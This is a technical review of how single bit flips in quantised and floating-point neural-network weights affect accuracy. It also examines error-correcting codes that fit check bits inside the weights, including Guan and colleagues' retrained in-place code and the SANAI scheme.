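Ribes and colleagues argue that a bit flip can change a fixed-point weight more than a floating-point one. This is true for most of a float's bits, except the top exponent bit. Of the 32 bits in a float, 23 are fraction bits, and flipping one changes the weight by at most half its value. In INT8, one flip in four hits the sign bit or the bit below it and moves the weight by at least a quarter of the range.

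Researchers injected one random bit flip at a time into three small classifiers and averaged the loss of accuracy over 1,000 tests. With 32-bit floats, the average loss stayed below one percentage point. In an 8-bit version of CaffeNet, a classifier for small colour images, a flip in the last layer's weights reduced accuracy by 10.4 points on average. When the researchers also pruned the network (set most of its weights to zero), the average loss reached 40.5 points. They injected faults only into the remaining weights, about 12 per cent of the original number, and each of these presumably mattered more. In a 4-bit version of LeNet-5, the average loss from a weight flip was at most 3.9 points before pruning and 17.8 after.

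An average over random flips hides the worst case for 32-bit floats. Only one flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit, so even if every such flip destroyed the network's accuracy, the average accuracy loss would rise by only two or three percentage points. Some of these flips do no harm, because ReLU, a common activation function, turns large negative values into zero.

The losses for 8-bit weights are harder to explain. At a rate of 0.0001, ResNet-50 would have about 20,000 bit flips in its 25 million INT8 weights, yet Milazzo and colleagues saw little loss. Ribes and colleagues did not investigate what caused their results, and without an explanation the figures are weak evidence about INT8 in general.

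*BitFlipScope* (2025) makes a similar claim about language models, that quantisation amplifies the effect of each bit flip. For this reason, it tests its method of finding flipped bits on an 8-bit version of LLaMA 3.2 3B. All its experiments use that version, so they do not test the claim.

A study from Valencia compares the formats more directly, though in a tiny network. Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, used a network that steers a small robot. It takes readings from three distance sensors and has a hidden layer of five neurons. They stored the same trained network as 32-bit floats, BF16 and INT8, then flipped every bit of every weight in turn. They counted any change of more than 5 per cent in an output as a failure. Combining their published percentages gives:

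| Format | Outputs changed per flip | Failures per flip | Failures per flip × bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 6.2% | 0.57% | 0.18 |
| BF16 | 10.2% | 1.21% | 0.19 |
| INT8 | 2.6% | 1.88% | 0.15 |

INT8 had the fewest changed outputs, but nearly three quarters of the changes were failures. A random flip was therefore about three times as likely to cause a failure in INT8 as in a 32-bit float. But an INT8 model has a quarter as many bits, so at the same bit error rate it would have slightly fewer failures. BF16 would have no fewer failures than the 32-bit float at the same bit error rate, because it keeps all eight exponent bits and drops only the sixteen lowest fraction bits, which were nearly harmless.

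The Valencia test probably understates the danger of bit flips in floats. The network passes its results through the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps them between −1 and 1, so even an enormous weight can only push a result to one end of that range. ReLU has no upper limit.

### Below eight bits

An INT4 weight has only four bits, and all of them matter. If INT4 and INT8 cover the same range, the average flip causes 2.6 times as much squared error in INT4. But the INT4 model receives half as many flips, which brings its total error close to that of INT8. Giving each small group of weights its own scale factor can reduce the total further by narrowing the range.

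In a binary network, every weight is either plus or minus the same number, and a flip reverses its sign. Every flip therefore matters, but it changes the weight by only twice the size of a typical weight. In an integer format, a flip can change a weight by as much as half the range, which is set by the largest weight. *From Arithmetic to Logic* tested INT8, INT4, INT2 and binary networks, using one scale factor per layer for the integers, and reports that resilience rose as precision fell. Binary networks remained usable up to a bit error rate of about 0.001. However, they can be less accurate when there are no flips. On spoken keywords, the 32-bit network was slightly more accurate until bits were flipped.

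Ternary weights, which are −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor, have a small advantage when each is stored in two bits. In two's complement the three values are 11, 00 and 01, and the pattern 10 is unused. If all three values are equally common, a third of single-bit flips produce 10. The decoder can detect these flips without extra check bits and set the weight to zero. Packing the weights more tightly would remove this check.

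*From Arithmetic to Logic* covers the most extreme case, networks with no numerical weights. Each neuron uses its $K$ input bits as an address in a table of $2^K$ entries and returns the bit stored there. The last layer counts the ones for each class. A neuron with six inputs has a table of 64 entries, and a flipped entry affects its output only when the inputs select that entry, which happens one time in 64 if all addresses are equally common. By contrast, a bit flip in a numerical weight affects its neuron whenever the corresponding input isn't zero.

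These lookup networks lost about 2 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent of their bits flipped and 8 per cent with 20 per cent flipped. Conventional floating-point networks for the same tasks collapsed at 1 per cent, and binary ones failed at slightly higher error rates. Networks with an even number of lookup layers partly recovered as the error rate approached 100 per cent. This is possible because opposite addresses often hold opposite values, so inverting every address and every table entry can cancel out.

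Part of this tolerance comes from extra storage. A six-input table takes 64 bits, while a binary neuron with six inputs needs only six weight bits. The tasks were also small, and according to the paper, current results do not show that lookup tables alone can replace large image classifiers or language models.

### One scale factor, many weights

If a flip multiplies a scale factor by 16, every weight in its group becomes 16 times larger, and the errors all go in the same direction instead of partly cancelling. Some quantisers also store a zero-point, an integer that they subtract from every stored weight before scaling. A flip in the zero-point shifts every weight in the group by the same amount.

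*From Arithmetic to Logic* gives the probability that a random flip hits these shared values as their share of all stored bits. This share depends on the group size. *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) describes two four-bit formats that recent NVIDIA chips support directly. MXFP4 uses one 8-bit scale factor for 32 weights, and NVFP4 uses one for 16. The table compares them with INT8 weights in a square layer of 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a size found in language models:

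| Format | Weights per scale factor | Share of bits in scale factors |
|---|---|---|
| INT8, one 32-bit scale factor per layer | 16.8 million | 0.00002% |
| INT8, one 32-bit scale factor per output channel | 4,096 | 0.1% |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 5.9% |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 11.1% |

When fewer weights share a scale factor, a random flip is more likely to hit a scale factor but damages fewer weights when it does. These effects balance, so a random flip damages on average about four weights through the scale factors in both INT8 layouts, and slightly fewer than two in both four-bit formats. With one scale factor per layer, that average comes from very rare flips that each ruin the entire layer.

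Bit flips can do both kinds of damage in MXFP4. The format takes 4.25 bits per value, and OpenAI uses it for the weights of its GPT-OSS models, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026). *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists the eight magnitudes a weight can have before scaling: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The sign is stored in a separate bit, so flipping it changes the weight by twice its magnitude and leaves zero unchanged. In INT4, a sign flip always changes the weight by eight steps.

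The scale factor is a power of two, stored as an 8-bit exponent with 127 added. Suppose it is 2⁻⁷, stored as 120, or 01111000. Flipping one of the three lowest bits makes all 32 weights 2, 4 or 16 times larger. Flipping one of the next four bits divides the weights by at least 256, leaving them close to zero. Flipping the top bit multiplies them by 2¹²⁸, as in BF16, but MXFP4 has only one such bit for every 32 weights, while BF16 has one in every weight.

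*Fault Analysis of Microscaling Formats on a RISC-V SoC* tested 8-bit relatives of MXFP4 by flipping every stored bit in turn. It used four networks of 28 to 114 parameters, with only four weights per scale factor. Over all 2,320 flips, the version with integer weights misclassified 14 times. The version whose weights had their own four-bit exponents misclassified 52 times, and the one with five-bit exponents misclassified 71 times. Across the three formats in the first network, 9 of 168 flips in scale factors caused an error, compared with 25 of 672 flips in weights. The networks are too small to rank the formats reliably. In one network, the format with four-bit exponents made no errors and the integer format made ten.

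Fault tests on language models sometimes leave out the scale factors. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), for example, defines its random faults over the INT8 weights in a model's linear layers, although each output channel also has a 32-bit floating-point scale factor. Such results apply to a system that stores its scale factors in protected memory.

### Variable-length codes

Weights become even more fragile when a lossless compressor encodes them as bit patterns of different lengths. Suppose it encodes the weight 0 as 0, 1 as 10, −1 as 110 and 2 as 111. It then stores the weights 0, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0 as 0100110100. If the second bit flips, the decoder receives 0000110100 and reads seven weights instead of six: 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1, 0.

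The decoder now produces seven weights instead of six. It soon finds the correct boundaries again, but every later weight is one place too far along and multiplies the wrong input. If the square layer above were stored as one continuous stream, a flip that changed the count would misplace about eight million weights on average, whereas a flip in an ordinary INT8 file would make one weight wrong.

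Compression reduces the number of flips, but not nearly enough to make up for the extra damage each one does. Splitting the stream into blocks with known starting points confines the damage to one block. The starting points take up memory, though, and a flip in one of them can misalign its whole block.

The closest measurement concerns seed-based methods, a different kind of compression with a similar weakness. These methods generate blocks of weights from short stored numbers called seeds. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many weights changed after a single bit flip in a layer of Llama-3-8B. One weight changed without quantisation, 8 changed with SeedLM, which is seed-based, and 70 changed with AWQ, a widely used quantisation method.

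In two other methods, S-Quant and Seed-Q, the damage spread to later blocks. The researchers simulated this spread by substituting those blocks. The damage changed 7.3 million weights in S-Quant and 16.8 million in Seed-Q, where that was 99.99 per cent of the layer. The relative error in Seed-Q was 1.41, about the same as if the layer had been replaced with unrelated weights of the same size.

### Harm per flip, harm per model and room for repair

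Judging the effect of lower precision therefore requires three measures: the damage from one flip, the total damage at a given bit error rate, and the spare bits available for repair. The next table applies the integer error formula at a bit error rate of 0.0001, assuming that the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the scale factors are intact. Total error is the average squared change in a weight as a percentage of $\sigma^2$. The last column repeats the earlier redundancy estimates.

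| Format | Flips per million weights | Typical change from one flip | Total error | Redundant bits in a 64-bit block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,600 | usually small, but enormous for one flip in 16 | dominated by exponent flips | about 22 |
| INT8, one scale factor per layer (ResNet-18) | 800 | 4.8σ | 1.8% | at least 16 |
| INT8, one scale factor per 576 weights | 800 | 1.4σ | 0.15% | 5 to 6 |
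| INT4, one scale factor per 32 weights | 400 | 1.6σ | 0.10% | about 6 |
| Binary | 100 | 1.6σ | 0.03% | about 0 |

Moving from BF16 to INT8 removes the enormous errors that bit flips can cause, and fitting the quantisation range more tightly reduces both the typical change per flip and the total change. The tighter range also uses up most of the bits that could hold an error-correcting code. Moving to INT4 makes each flip slightly worse but lowers the total again, and the six redundant bits must then cover sixteen weights instead of eight.

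In the Valencia experiments, Gracia-Morán and colleagues also tested codes that protect only the high-order bits of each weight, with the check bits stored separately. For 32-bit floats, eight check bits protected the upper 16 bits, and no single flip caused a failure. Six check bits for the upper ten bits of BF16 worked equally well. For INT8, four check bits protected the upper four bits, but some single flips still caused failures because the lower four bits of an integer matter too. Codes that covered the whole INT8 weight eliminated these failures.

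The check bits added 25 per cent to the size of the 32-bit floats and 50 per cent to INT8. An INT8 weight with its four check bits still takes up only 12 bits, compared with 40 for a protected 32-bit float and 16 for an unprotected BF16 weight.

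## Why can correcting a single flip in 8-bit weights require retraining?

The Valencia codes that covered whole INT8 weights prevented every single-flip failure, but their check bits take up separate memory. In 2019, Guan and colleagues tried to give INT8 weights the full SEC-DED guarantee without enlarging the model. They worked with convolutional neural networks, image classifiers that slide small filters over a picture, and presented their in-place code as the first to protect such networks without using extra memory. Rahaman and colleagues list an older scheme, weight nulling, that also stores parity bits in the weights, but it sets a damaged weight to zero instead of restoring it.

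### Seven idle bits for seven check bits

In an INT8 weight from −64 to 63, bit 6 only repeats the sign bit, so it can be used to store something else. In all nine classifiers that Guan and colleagues measured, more than 99.7 per cent of the weights have magnitudes below 64. If seven of the eight weights in a 64-bit block are in this range, their spare bits can hold the seven check bits of a (64,57) code, while the eighth weight keeps all its bits and can take any value. The block then carries 7 × 7 + 8 = 57 data bits, which is the number the code accepts.

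Suppose one of the seven small weights is 5, or 00000101, and its check bit is 1. Memory then holds 01000101, which an ordinary INT8 processor would read as 69. The decoder first runs the SEC-DED check over all 64 bits and repairs any single flip. It then copies the weight's sign bit, 0, into position 6, which restores 00000101. The repair must come first, or the decoder could copy a flipped sign bit into a second position. Guan and colleagues route the check bits to the right inputs of a standard SEC-DED circuit. They expect no added delay, since the copying needs only extra wires.

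### Large weights can be anywhere in a block

The decoder must identify which weight in a block is full-size. A rule that only the eighth weight may be large (outside −64 to 63) would make this easy, but Guan and colleagues found large weights spread almost evenly over the eight positions. In SqueezeNet, about 380 blocks have one in the first position. The rule therefore suits only about one large weight in eight.

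Recording which of the eight positions holds the large weight takes three bits per block. The block would then carry 60 data bits, leaving only four of its 64 bits for checks, and a SEC-DED code needs seven. Storing the three bits elsewhere would enlarge the model by 4.7 per cent, and blocks with two large weights would still have too few spare bits. If large weights occur independently, SqueezeNet has about 20 such blocks among its 150,000.

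Guan and colleagues therefore fix the position and change the network to suit it. Clipping the weights of a finished network is not enough. In SqueezeNet, clipping the first seven weights of every block to the permitted range reduces accuracy from 57 per cent to about 11, although it changes only about one weight in 500. The largest of the changed weights move by 64 steps, as far as a flip in bit 6 would move them.

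### Training the large weights into place

The remedy is called weight-distribution-oriented training. It starts from a finished network and repeats these steps for every batch of training images:

1. It runs one round of quantisation-aware training, which ends with a new set of quantised weights. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the classification error plus 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights. The second term discourages large weights in general.
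2. It forces the first seven weights of each block into range. Anything above 63 becomes 63, and anything below −64 becomes −64.
3. It makes the same change in the full-precision copy of the weights. Without this step, the next rounding would bring the old large weight back.

Training stops when the accuracy after forcing matches that of the ordinary INT8 network. Clipping works here because later batches can adjust the other weights to compensate for each clipped weight.

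The loss of accuracy that retraining has to repair can be large, as it is for SqueezeNet. The INT8 network starts at 57.01 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. After the first iteration, its accuracy is 31.38 per cent before forcing and 11.54 per cent after it. Guan and colleagues do not explain why accuracy falls so far before forcing. After 46,000 iterations of 128 images each, about four passes through the training set, it reaches 57.11 per cent.

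VGG16, an older classifier with 138 million weights, needed 20 passes and finished at 71.50 per cent, 0.01 points below its starting accuracy. The other networks recovered within a few thousand iterations, less than one pass. In the six networks whose progress the researchers plot, the number of large weights in the first seven positions started between about 3,500 and 80,000 and in most cases fell almost to zero. One version of VGG16 still had about 10,000 after 8,000 iterations, but by then clipping them no longer reduced its accuracy below the INT8 level.

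Guan and colleagues also tried the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which other researchers had used successfully to prune and quantise networks. ADMM keeps two versions of the weights, one that minimises the loss and one that is the nearest set of weights satisfying the range rule. A penalty pulls the two together, and the method keeps a running total of the differences between them to correct the next round.

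In this case ADMM did not reduce the number of large weights in the first seven positions. It also cannot guarantee that the weights obey the rule when training ends, so the researchers had to clip the remaining large weights afterwards. This sharply reduced accuracy, and no further training followed to recover it. The simpler method avoids this problem because it enforces the rule after every batch.

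### How well the code works

To test the code, Guan and colleagues flipped random bits in the stored weights of three networks, repeating each test ten times. They compared the in-place code with no protection, with the standard SEC-DED code and with the parity scheme that sets a damaged weight to zero. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in the units of the paper:

| Network | Bit error rate | No protection | Parity with zeroing | Standard SEC-DED | In-place code |
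|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.0001 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| VGG16 | 0.001 | 21.93 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0001 | 4.35 | 0.59 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 72.96 | 4.35 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.0001 | 9.39 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.001 | 64.83 | 8.16 | 5.37 | 5.19 |
| Extra memory | | none | 12.5% | 12.5% | none |

The units of the accuracy drops are unclear. ResNet-18 cannot lose 72.96 percentage points from a clean accuracy of 69.07 per cent, and SqueezeNet cannot lose 64.83 points from 57.01 per cent. The drops may be relative losses or use another measure, such as how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The ranking of the four methods should be the same either way.

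The in-place code and the standard code perform equally well, within the spread of the ten repetitions, as expected, since both correct one flip per block. At a bit error rate of 0.001, about 6 per cent of flips survive the code, which leaves an error rate of roughly 0.00006. The protected network's losses should then be somewhat more than half those of an unprotected network at 0.0001, and they are in fact 55 to 69 per cent as large.

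Parity with zeroing performs surprisingly close to correction. For VGG16 at 0.001, the two are equal within the measurement spread. The gap is larger for SqueezeNet, 8.16 against 5.37, but the parity result varied by 2.4 between repetitions. Most of the benefit of a SEC-DED code in these tests therefore comes from finding the damaged weights rather than restoring their exact values.

### Is the retraining necessary?

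A (64,57) code requires only that the eight weights of a block fit into 57 bits, or 89 per cent of their original size. ResNet-18 has at least 16 redundant bits per block before any retraining, so there is room in principle. For other models, *Transforms for LLM Quantization* cites measurements in which lossless compression reduced already quantised models to about 85 to 91 per cent of their size, so some have about enough redundancy on average. Files in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on home computers, did not shrink at all, so they have no redundancy that an ordinary compressor can find.

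A small change to the layout would remove the need for retraining in networks like ResNet-18. Position 6 of the eight weights in a block would always hold the seven check bits and one flag. If every weight in the block is between −64 and 63, the flag is 0 and the decoder restores position 6 from the sign bit, as before. If any weight is outside that range, the flag is 1, and the encoder replaces the lowest bit of each weight with the bit that belongs in position 6. After correcting errors, the decoder moves that bit back and sets the lowest bit to 0.

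Every block now carries seven bits for each of its eight weights, plus the flag, which again makes 57 bits. The code also covers the flag, so a single flip there does no harm. Large weights can occur anywhere, even several in one block. In blocks that contain a large weight, each weight can be off by at most one quantisation step. About one block in 600 is affected in ResNet-18 and one in 60 in SqueezeNet. All other weights keep their exact INT8 values, and the model needs no extra memory.

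This is a calculation, and the layout would need testing. However, in *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network*, Lee and Yang built a code that uses a similar principle and needs no additional training. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* describes the code as replacing high-order bits in small weights and the two lowest bits in large ones with check bits. The task is easier still with floating-point weights. In *MATE*, Jang and Hong (2021) replaced some of the fraction bits with check bits and needed neither retraining nor extra memory.

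Another option is to use a little extra memory to store a list of the large weights. ResNet-18 has roughly 2,300 of them, and a 24-bit number is enough to identify any of its 11.7 million weights, so the list would take about 7 kilobytes, or 0.06 per cent of the model. For SqueezeNet it would take about 0.6 per cent. The list would need its own protection, and the decoder would have to consult it when reading a block, which is much slower than copying a bit along a wire.

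Retraining is therefore needed because Guan and colleagues wanted to combine check bits in fixed places, a full-precision step for every weight, guaranteed correction of any single flip and no extra memory. Giving up one step of precision in a few blocks, or using a fraction of a per cent more memory, makes retraining unnecessary. The advantage of retraining is that it allows a very simple decoder.

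### What retraining costs

Retraining needs suitable training images and the software and hardware to run the training. Most of these classifiers needed only modest computing power, and Guan and colleagues used machines with one consumer GPU each. But a company that downloads a finished network may not have the data. Lee and Yang say they avoid retraining because of the size of training sets and the amount of computation.

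Retraining can also change any weight, including those that were already in range, so the new network may misclassify different images from the original even if its average accuracy is the same. Guan and colleagues propose their code for self-driving cars and aerospace, where a manufacturer would have to validate the new network before using it. They report only overall accuracy, so their results do not show how many individual answers changed. Any later update to the weights would also have to satisfy the range rule.

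### The reviewers' objections

In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked why all the weights could not be stored in seven bits, if restricting seven out of eight of them to that range did not lower accuracy. This is a good objection, because eight 7-bit weights with a SEC-DED code occupy 56 + 7 = 63 bits, one fewer than the in-place block. The in-place scheme is very close to a 7-bit network with ordinary error correction, and it takes "no extra memory" only in comparison with an 8-bit network. Its advantages are that one weight in eight can still be large and that each weight still occupies a whole byte, which suits existing INT8 software.

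The same reviewer pointed out that a network that works with four-bit weights would do better with conventional error correction, since a 12.5 per cent overhead would bring it to only 4.5 bits per weight instead of 8. Guan and colleagues defended eight bits as a robust general choice that common software libraries support, and left lower precision to future work. The reviewer accepted the practical argument but still objected to calling INT8 the most fault-resistant format. Guan and colleagues had based that claim on comparisons with higher precision, not lower.

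The reviewer was also concerned about a network's inputs and intermediate results, which the code does not protect. Guan and colleagues point out that these data are short-lived and cite earlier work that found them much less sensitive to flips. In a second comment, the reviewer noted that the special wiring works only if every byte it decodes is a weight, so intermediate results need a separate memory or a way to bypass the decoder. The reviewer doubted that saving 12.5 per cent of the weight memory would justify either. Whether it does depends on the device, because a chip that already keeps its weights in a separate memory avoids most of the extra hardware.

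A further objection, which the published paper does not discuss, was that attackers would know where the large weights are. The fixed layout probably reveals little, since an attacker with a copy of the model can find its large weights anyway. The in-place code has a more serious weakness, which it shares with every SEC-DED code: an attacker who knows which bits form a codeword can aim two flips at it. For this reason, Rahaman and colleagues use a secret key to choose which weights share a codeword.

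Another reviewer asked how training could be guaranteed to converge if it simply clipped the weights after each batch. Guan and colleagues give no proof, but every network they tested recovered its accuracy to within 0.01 points. That is reassuring for similar classifiers, but a user would have to check how well any new network tolerates INT8 rounding and what share of its weights are large, as the first of these reviewers noted. NeurIPS accepted the paper with a short summary that calls the solutions straightforward and credits the paper mainly with bringing the problem to machine-learning researchers' attention.

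### Stronger codes, fewer bits and other networks

Guan and colleagues suggest that their training could make room for codes that correct more flips. A 64-bit code that corrects two flips, such as Lee and Yang's, has 14 check bits. With the in-place layout, the first seven weights of each block would each have to give up two bits, which would limit them to values between −32 and 31. This range excludes about 17 times as many weights as the original one in ResNet-18, and about 22 times as many in SqueezeNet, so the training would have much more to repair.

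They also warn that formats with fewer than eight bits may have fewer idle bits. Well-fitted scale factors also use up idle bits, even in INT8. With one scale factor per layer, forcing changes a weight in about 0.14 per cent of ResNet-18's blocks and 1.5 per cent of SqueezeNet's. For INT8 with one scale factor per 576 weights, the bell-curve estimate rises to about half of all blocks. Only seven of the sixteen weights in an INT4 block need to give up a bit, but with one scale factor per 32 weights, forcing would still change at least one of those seven in about three quarters of the blocks. Retraining might repair that too, but its success with SqueezeNet, where one weight in 500 changed, is weak evidence that it would.

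In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much storing check bits in fixed positions can harm INT4 language models. Their system detects tampering but does not correct errors. It hides 36 check bits in the lowest bits of every 512 weights, far fewer per weight than seven check bits for sixteen weights. Writing the check bits into predetermined positions still raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 29.5 per cent in TinyLlama, a small language model.

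Choosing the least harmful positions reduced the increase to 0.45 per cent. The researchers then reduced it to 0.07 per cent by embedding the check bits during GPTQ, a post-training quantisation method that offsets earlier errors by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded. For INT8 models, the increase was at most 0.02 per cent. These results show that the positions matter much more at four bits, and that a quantiser can compensate for most of the damage without a new training run. They do not show how Guan and colleagues' method would perform at INT4, because the check bits went into low-order bits and no retraining followed.

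At about three bits per weight, *LEAN* (2026) adds memory instead. At this precision, a single sign flip can change almost any weight by as much as its own magnitude, so protecting a small group of important weights no longer works. The scheme groups 1,023 sign bits into a codeword and adds check bits that can correct 19 flips, which takes 0.19 bits per weight. The ImageNet classifiers needed a stronger code that corrects 79 flips, and a total of 4.09 bits per weight.

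*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* detects errors without correcting them and leaves quantised models to future research. Rahaman and colleagues correct errors in quantised vision transformers and language models without retraining, by protecting only the high-order bits of the most sensitive layers and storing the check bits in the low-order bits of other layers.

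## Can check bits be fitted into quantised weights without retraining?

Guan and colleagues retrained each network so that seven weights in every block of eight had an idle bit. Without retraining, a protection scheme has to use bits that are already idle or overwrite bits that still carry part of a weight's value. Researchers have published at least five schemes that work without retraining since 2017. They differ in which bits they replace and in what the decoder does when a check fails.

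### Parity bits that only detect errors

*Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (Qin, Sun and Vucinic, 2017) proposes weight nulling, which replaces the lowest bit of every weight with a parity bit. The decoder sets a weight to zero if its parity check fails. The parity baseline that Guan and colleagues tested works the same way but keeps the parity bits in extra memory.

The INT8 weight 5 is stored as 00000101. Dropping the lowest bit leaves 0000010, which represents 4 because the step has doubled. These seven bits contain a single 1, so the parity bit is set to 1 to make the number of ones even. If the sign bit then flips, the number of ones becomes odd and the decoder returns 0. The error is 5 original steps, compared with well over 100 if the flip had gone undetected.

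Qin and colleagues used 16-bit integers on a linear scale, where losing the lowest bit costs almost nothing. For each network they looked for the highest bit error rate at which average accuracy stayed above 95 per cent of its original value:

| Task | Without weight nulling | With weight nulling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
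| Cats and dogs | 0.000001 | 0.00025 |
| Film reviews, flips in the recurrent layer | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Film reviews, flips in the word-embedding layer | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The most fragile networks gained most. Networks that already survive a 1 per cent error rate gain less, partly because at that rate about one 16-bit weight in a hundred has two flips, which a parity check misses. At 6 per cent, if flips are independent, the decoder would set about 32 per cent of INT8 weights to zero and miss errors in another 7 per cent.

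Burel, Evans and Anghel proposed opportunistic parity in *Zero-Overhead Protection for CNN Weights* (2021). Rahaman and colleagues describe it as parity stored inside the weights and applied to blocks, but do not say which bits it replaces or what happens to a block that fails its check. Parity alone cannot locate a flip, so the method presumably limits the damage, as weight nulling does, rather than restoring the weights.

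### Codes that correct errors within a block

Lee and Yang's value-aware parity insertion restores damaged weights instead of setting them to zero. According to *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, the method's check bits replace high-order bits in small weights and the two lowest bits in large ones. The high-order bits of a small weight just repeat its sign, so only large weights should lose precision, by at most three quantisation steps.

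Lee and Yang report that, with their scheme, networks kept their accuracy at error rates 122.5 times as high, on average, as with weight nulling, and 15.1 times as high as with the in-place code. A code that corrects two flips in each 64-bit block, instead of one, would give a similar gain over the in-place code. At a bit error rate of 0.000014, the in-place code leaves an expected 0.6 uncorrectable blocks in ResNet-18, and a two-flip code would leave as many at a rate of about 0.0002. In their abstract, Lee and Yang claim a reduced storage overhead rather than zero, so the scheme may need some memory outside the weights, for example to mark the large ones.

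E3-CODE, which Kamineni, Rahaman and colleagues presented in 2026 at the chip-design conference DAC, also corrects errors with check bits inside the weights. According to Rahaman and colleagues, it treats all layers and bit positions alike and keeps the check bits next to the data they protect. They add that earlier embedded codes, presumably including E3-CODE, require solving an integer program (an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns) to place the check bits. Such problems need commercial solvers, and the solving time grows sharply with the number of layers. They do not say which bits E3-CODE replaces or how its stronger variant, E3-CODE-H, differs.

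### SANAI moves the check bits to other layers

Rahaman and colleagues based SANAI on the observations that bit flips do far more harm in some layers than in others, and far more in high-order bits than in low-order ones.

1. It flips 2 per cent of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how far accuracy falls. The most sensitive layers go into the protected set until that set holds a chosen share of the weights, called the coverage.
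2. It takes the top $K$ bits of each protected weight. With $K=3$, sixteen weights supply 48 data bits, and a BCH code computes check bits that can correct up to 12 flips in the codeword.
3. It writes the check bits into low-order bits of the least sensitive layers, which act as carriers.
4. A secret key determines which weights share a codeword, so that neighbouring weights end up in different ones.
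5. When the network is needed, the decoder uses the key to collect the check bits, corrects the top $K$ bits of the protected weights and leaves their other bits as it finds them.

With $K=3$, a flip in one of the unprotected low-order bits changes an INT8 weight by at most 16 steps, compared with 128 for a sign flip. The carriers' own high-order bits have no protection.

Protecting only a few layers saves many check bits. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the layers that contain the most damaging 1 per cent of weights hold 24.8 per cent of the model. Protecting only those layers kept accuracy at 95.0 per cent when 6 per cent of the bits flipped. The procedure does not retrain the network, but step 1 needs some labelled examples because it measures accuracy.

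### How much of a network can it protect?

Each protected weight needs check bits, and each carrier has room for only a few. Suppose a network has $W$ weights and the protected layers hold a share $\rho$ of them. Every $k$ data bits need $r$ check bits, which the encoder may store in $R$ copies. The other $(1-\rho)W$ weights are carriers, and each group of $L$ carriers holds $B$ check bits. Everything fits if

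$$\rho W\,\frac{KRr}{k}\;\le\;(1-\rho)W\,\frac{B}{L}$$

Solving for $\rho$ gives the largest share that the scheme can protect:

$$\rho^*=\frac{Bk}{Bk+LKRr}$$

SANAI's stronger code stores 88 check bits for 48 data bits. With one copy and one carrier per group, the limits are:

| Spare bits per carrier | $K=3$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 41% | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | 29% | 25% |
| 1 | 15% | 12% | 10% |

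Rahaman and colleagues state the limit as 48 per cent, which holds for five spare bits and three protected ones. But they protect four bits in most of their ImageNet networks and in all their language models, and five in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Check bits that do not fit into the carriers go into the low-order bits of the protected layers, which is how ViT-B/16 reaches 43.5 per cent coverage although its limit is 35 per cent.

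The figure of 88 check bits is odd because a BCH code with 127-bit codewords and 50 data bits has only 77. The software probably reserves seven bits for each of the 12 correctable flips, then rounds the total of 84 up to 88 bits, or 11 whole bytes. The same rule would turn the 28 check bits of SANAI's weaker code into the 32 that Rahaman and colleagues report. Storing only 77 bits would raise the limit from 48 to 51 per cent.

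### What five bits per carrier cost

Rahaman and colleagues write that embedding moves a carrier by at most one low-order step. Their proof covers one check bit per carrier, where the encoder only has to make the integer odd or even and a change of one step is enough. Their experiments, however, put five check bits in each carrier.

An INT8 weight that carries five check bits has only three bits left for its own value. Its lowest five bits must match a given pattern, so the usable integers are 32 steps apart and the nearest can be up to 16 steps away. For example, if the weight 5 has to carry the pattern 11010, the closest match is 11111010, which is −6. With the scale factor from the earlier examples, the weight changes from 0.025 to −0.030.

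For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 19.3 per cent coverage, this affects about a fifth of all the weights. Spreading the check bits over all the carriers would need only two bits in each and, except at the ends of the range, would move no carrier by more than two steps. The language models don't have this option, because at 40 per cent coverage and $K=4$ the formula requires 4.9 check bits in every carrier. Almost every unprotected weight would therefore keep just three bits of its value.

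Yet the published results show no loss from embedding the check bits. For nine language models, perplexity without bit flips is identical to two decimals with and without SANAI. ResNet-50 on ImageNet has a clean accuracy of 82.83 per cent in every run, whether the code corrects 4 flips or 20. This is hard to believe, because the language models with fewer than 7 billion parameters use one scale factor per weight matrix. If the weights follow a bell curve, a typical weight is then about 25 steps from zero, and embedding five bits would typically move it by 9 steps. Either these layers tolerate 3-bit weights remarkably well, or the measurements leave out some or all of the embedding. If they leave it out, the accuracy figures measure how well the code corrects errors, but not how well a network would perform with all its check bits in place.

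Rahaman and colleagues show little loss in model quality when they add check bits to exported model files, but they use far fewer check bits. In DistilGPT-2, a small language model, they placed about 885,000 check bits in the table that converts words into numbers. That is roughly one for every 44 weights in the table, and it raised perplexity by 0.04.

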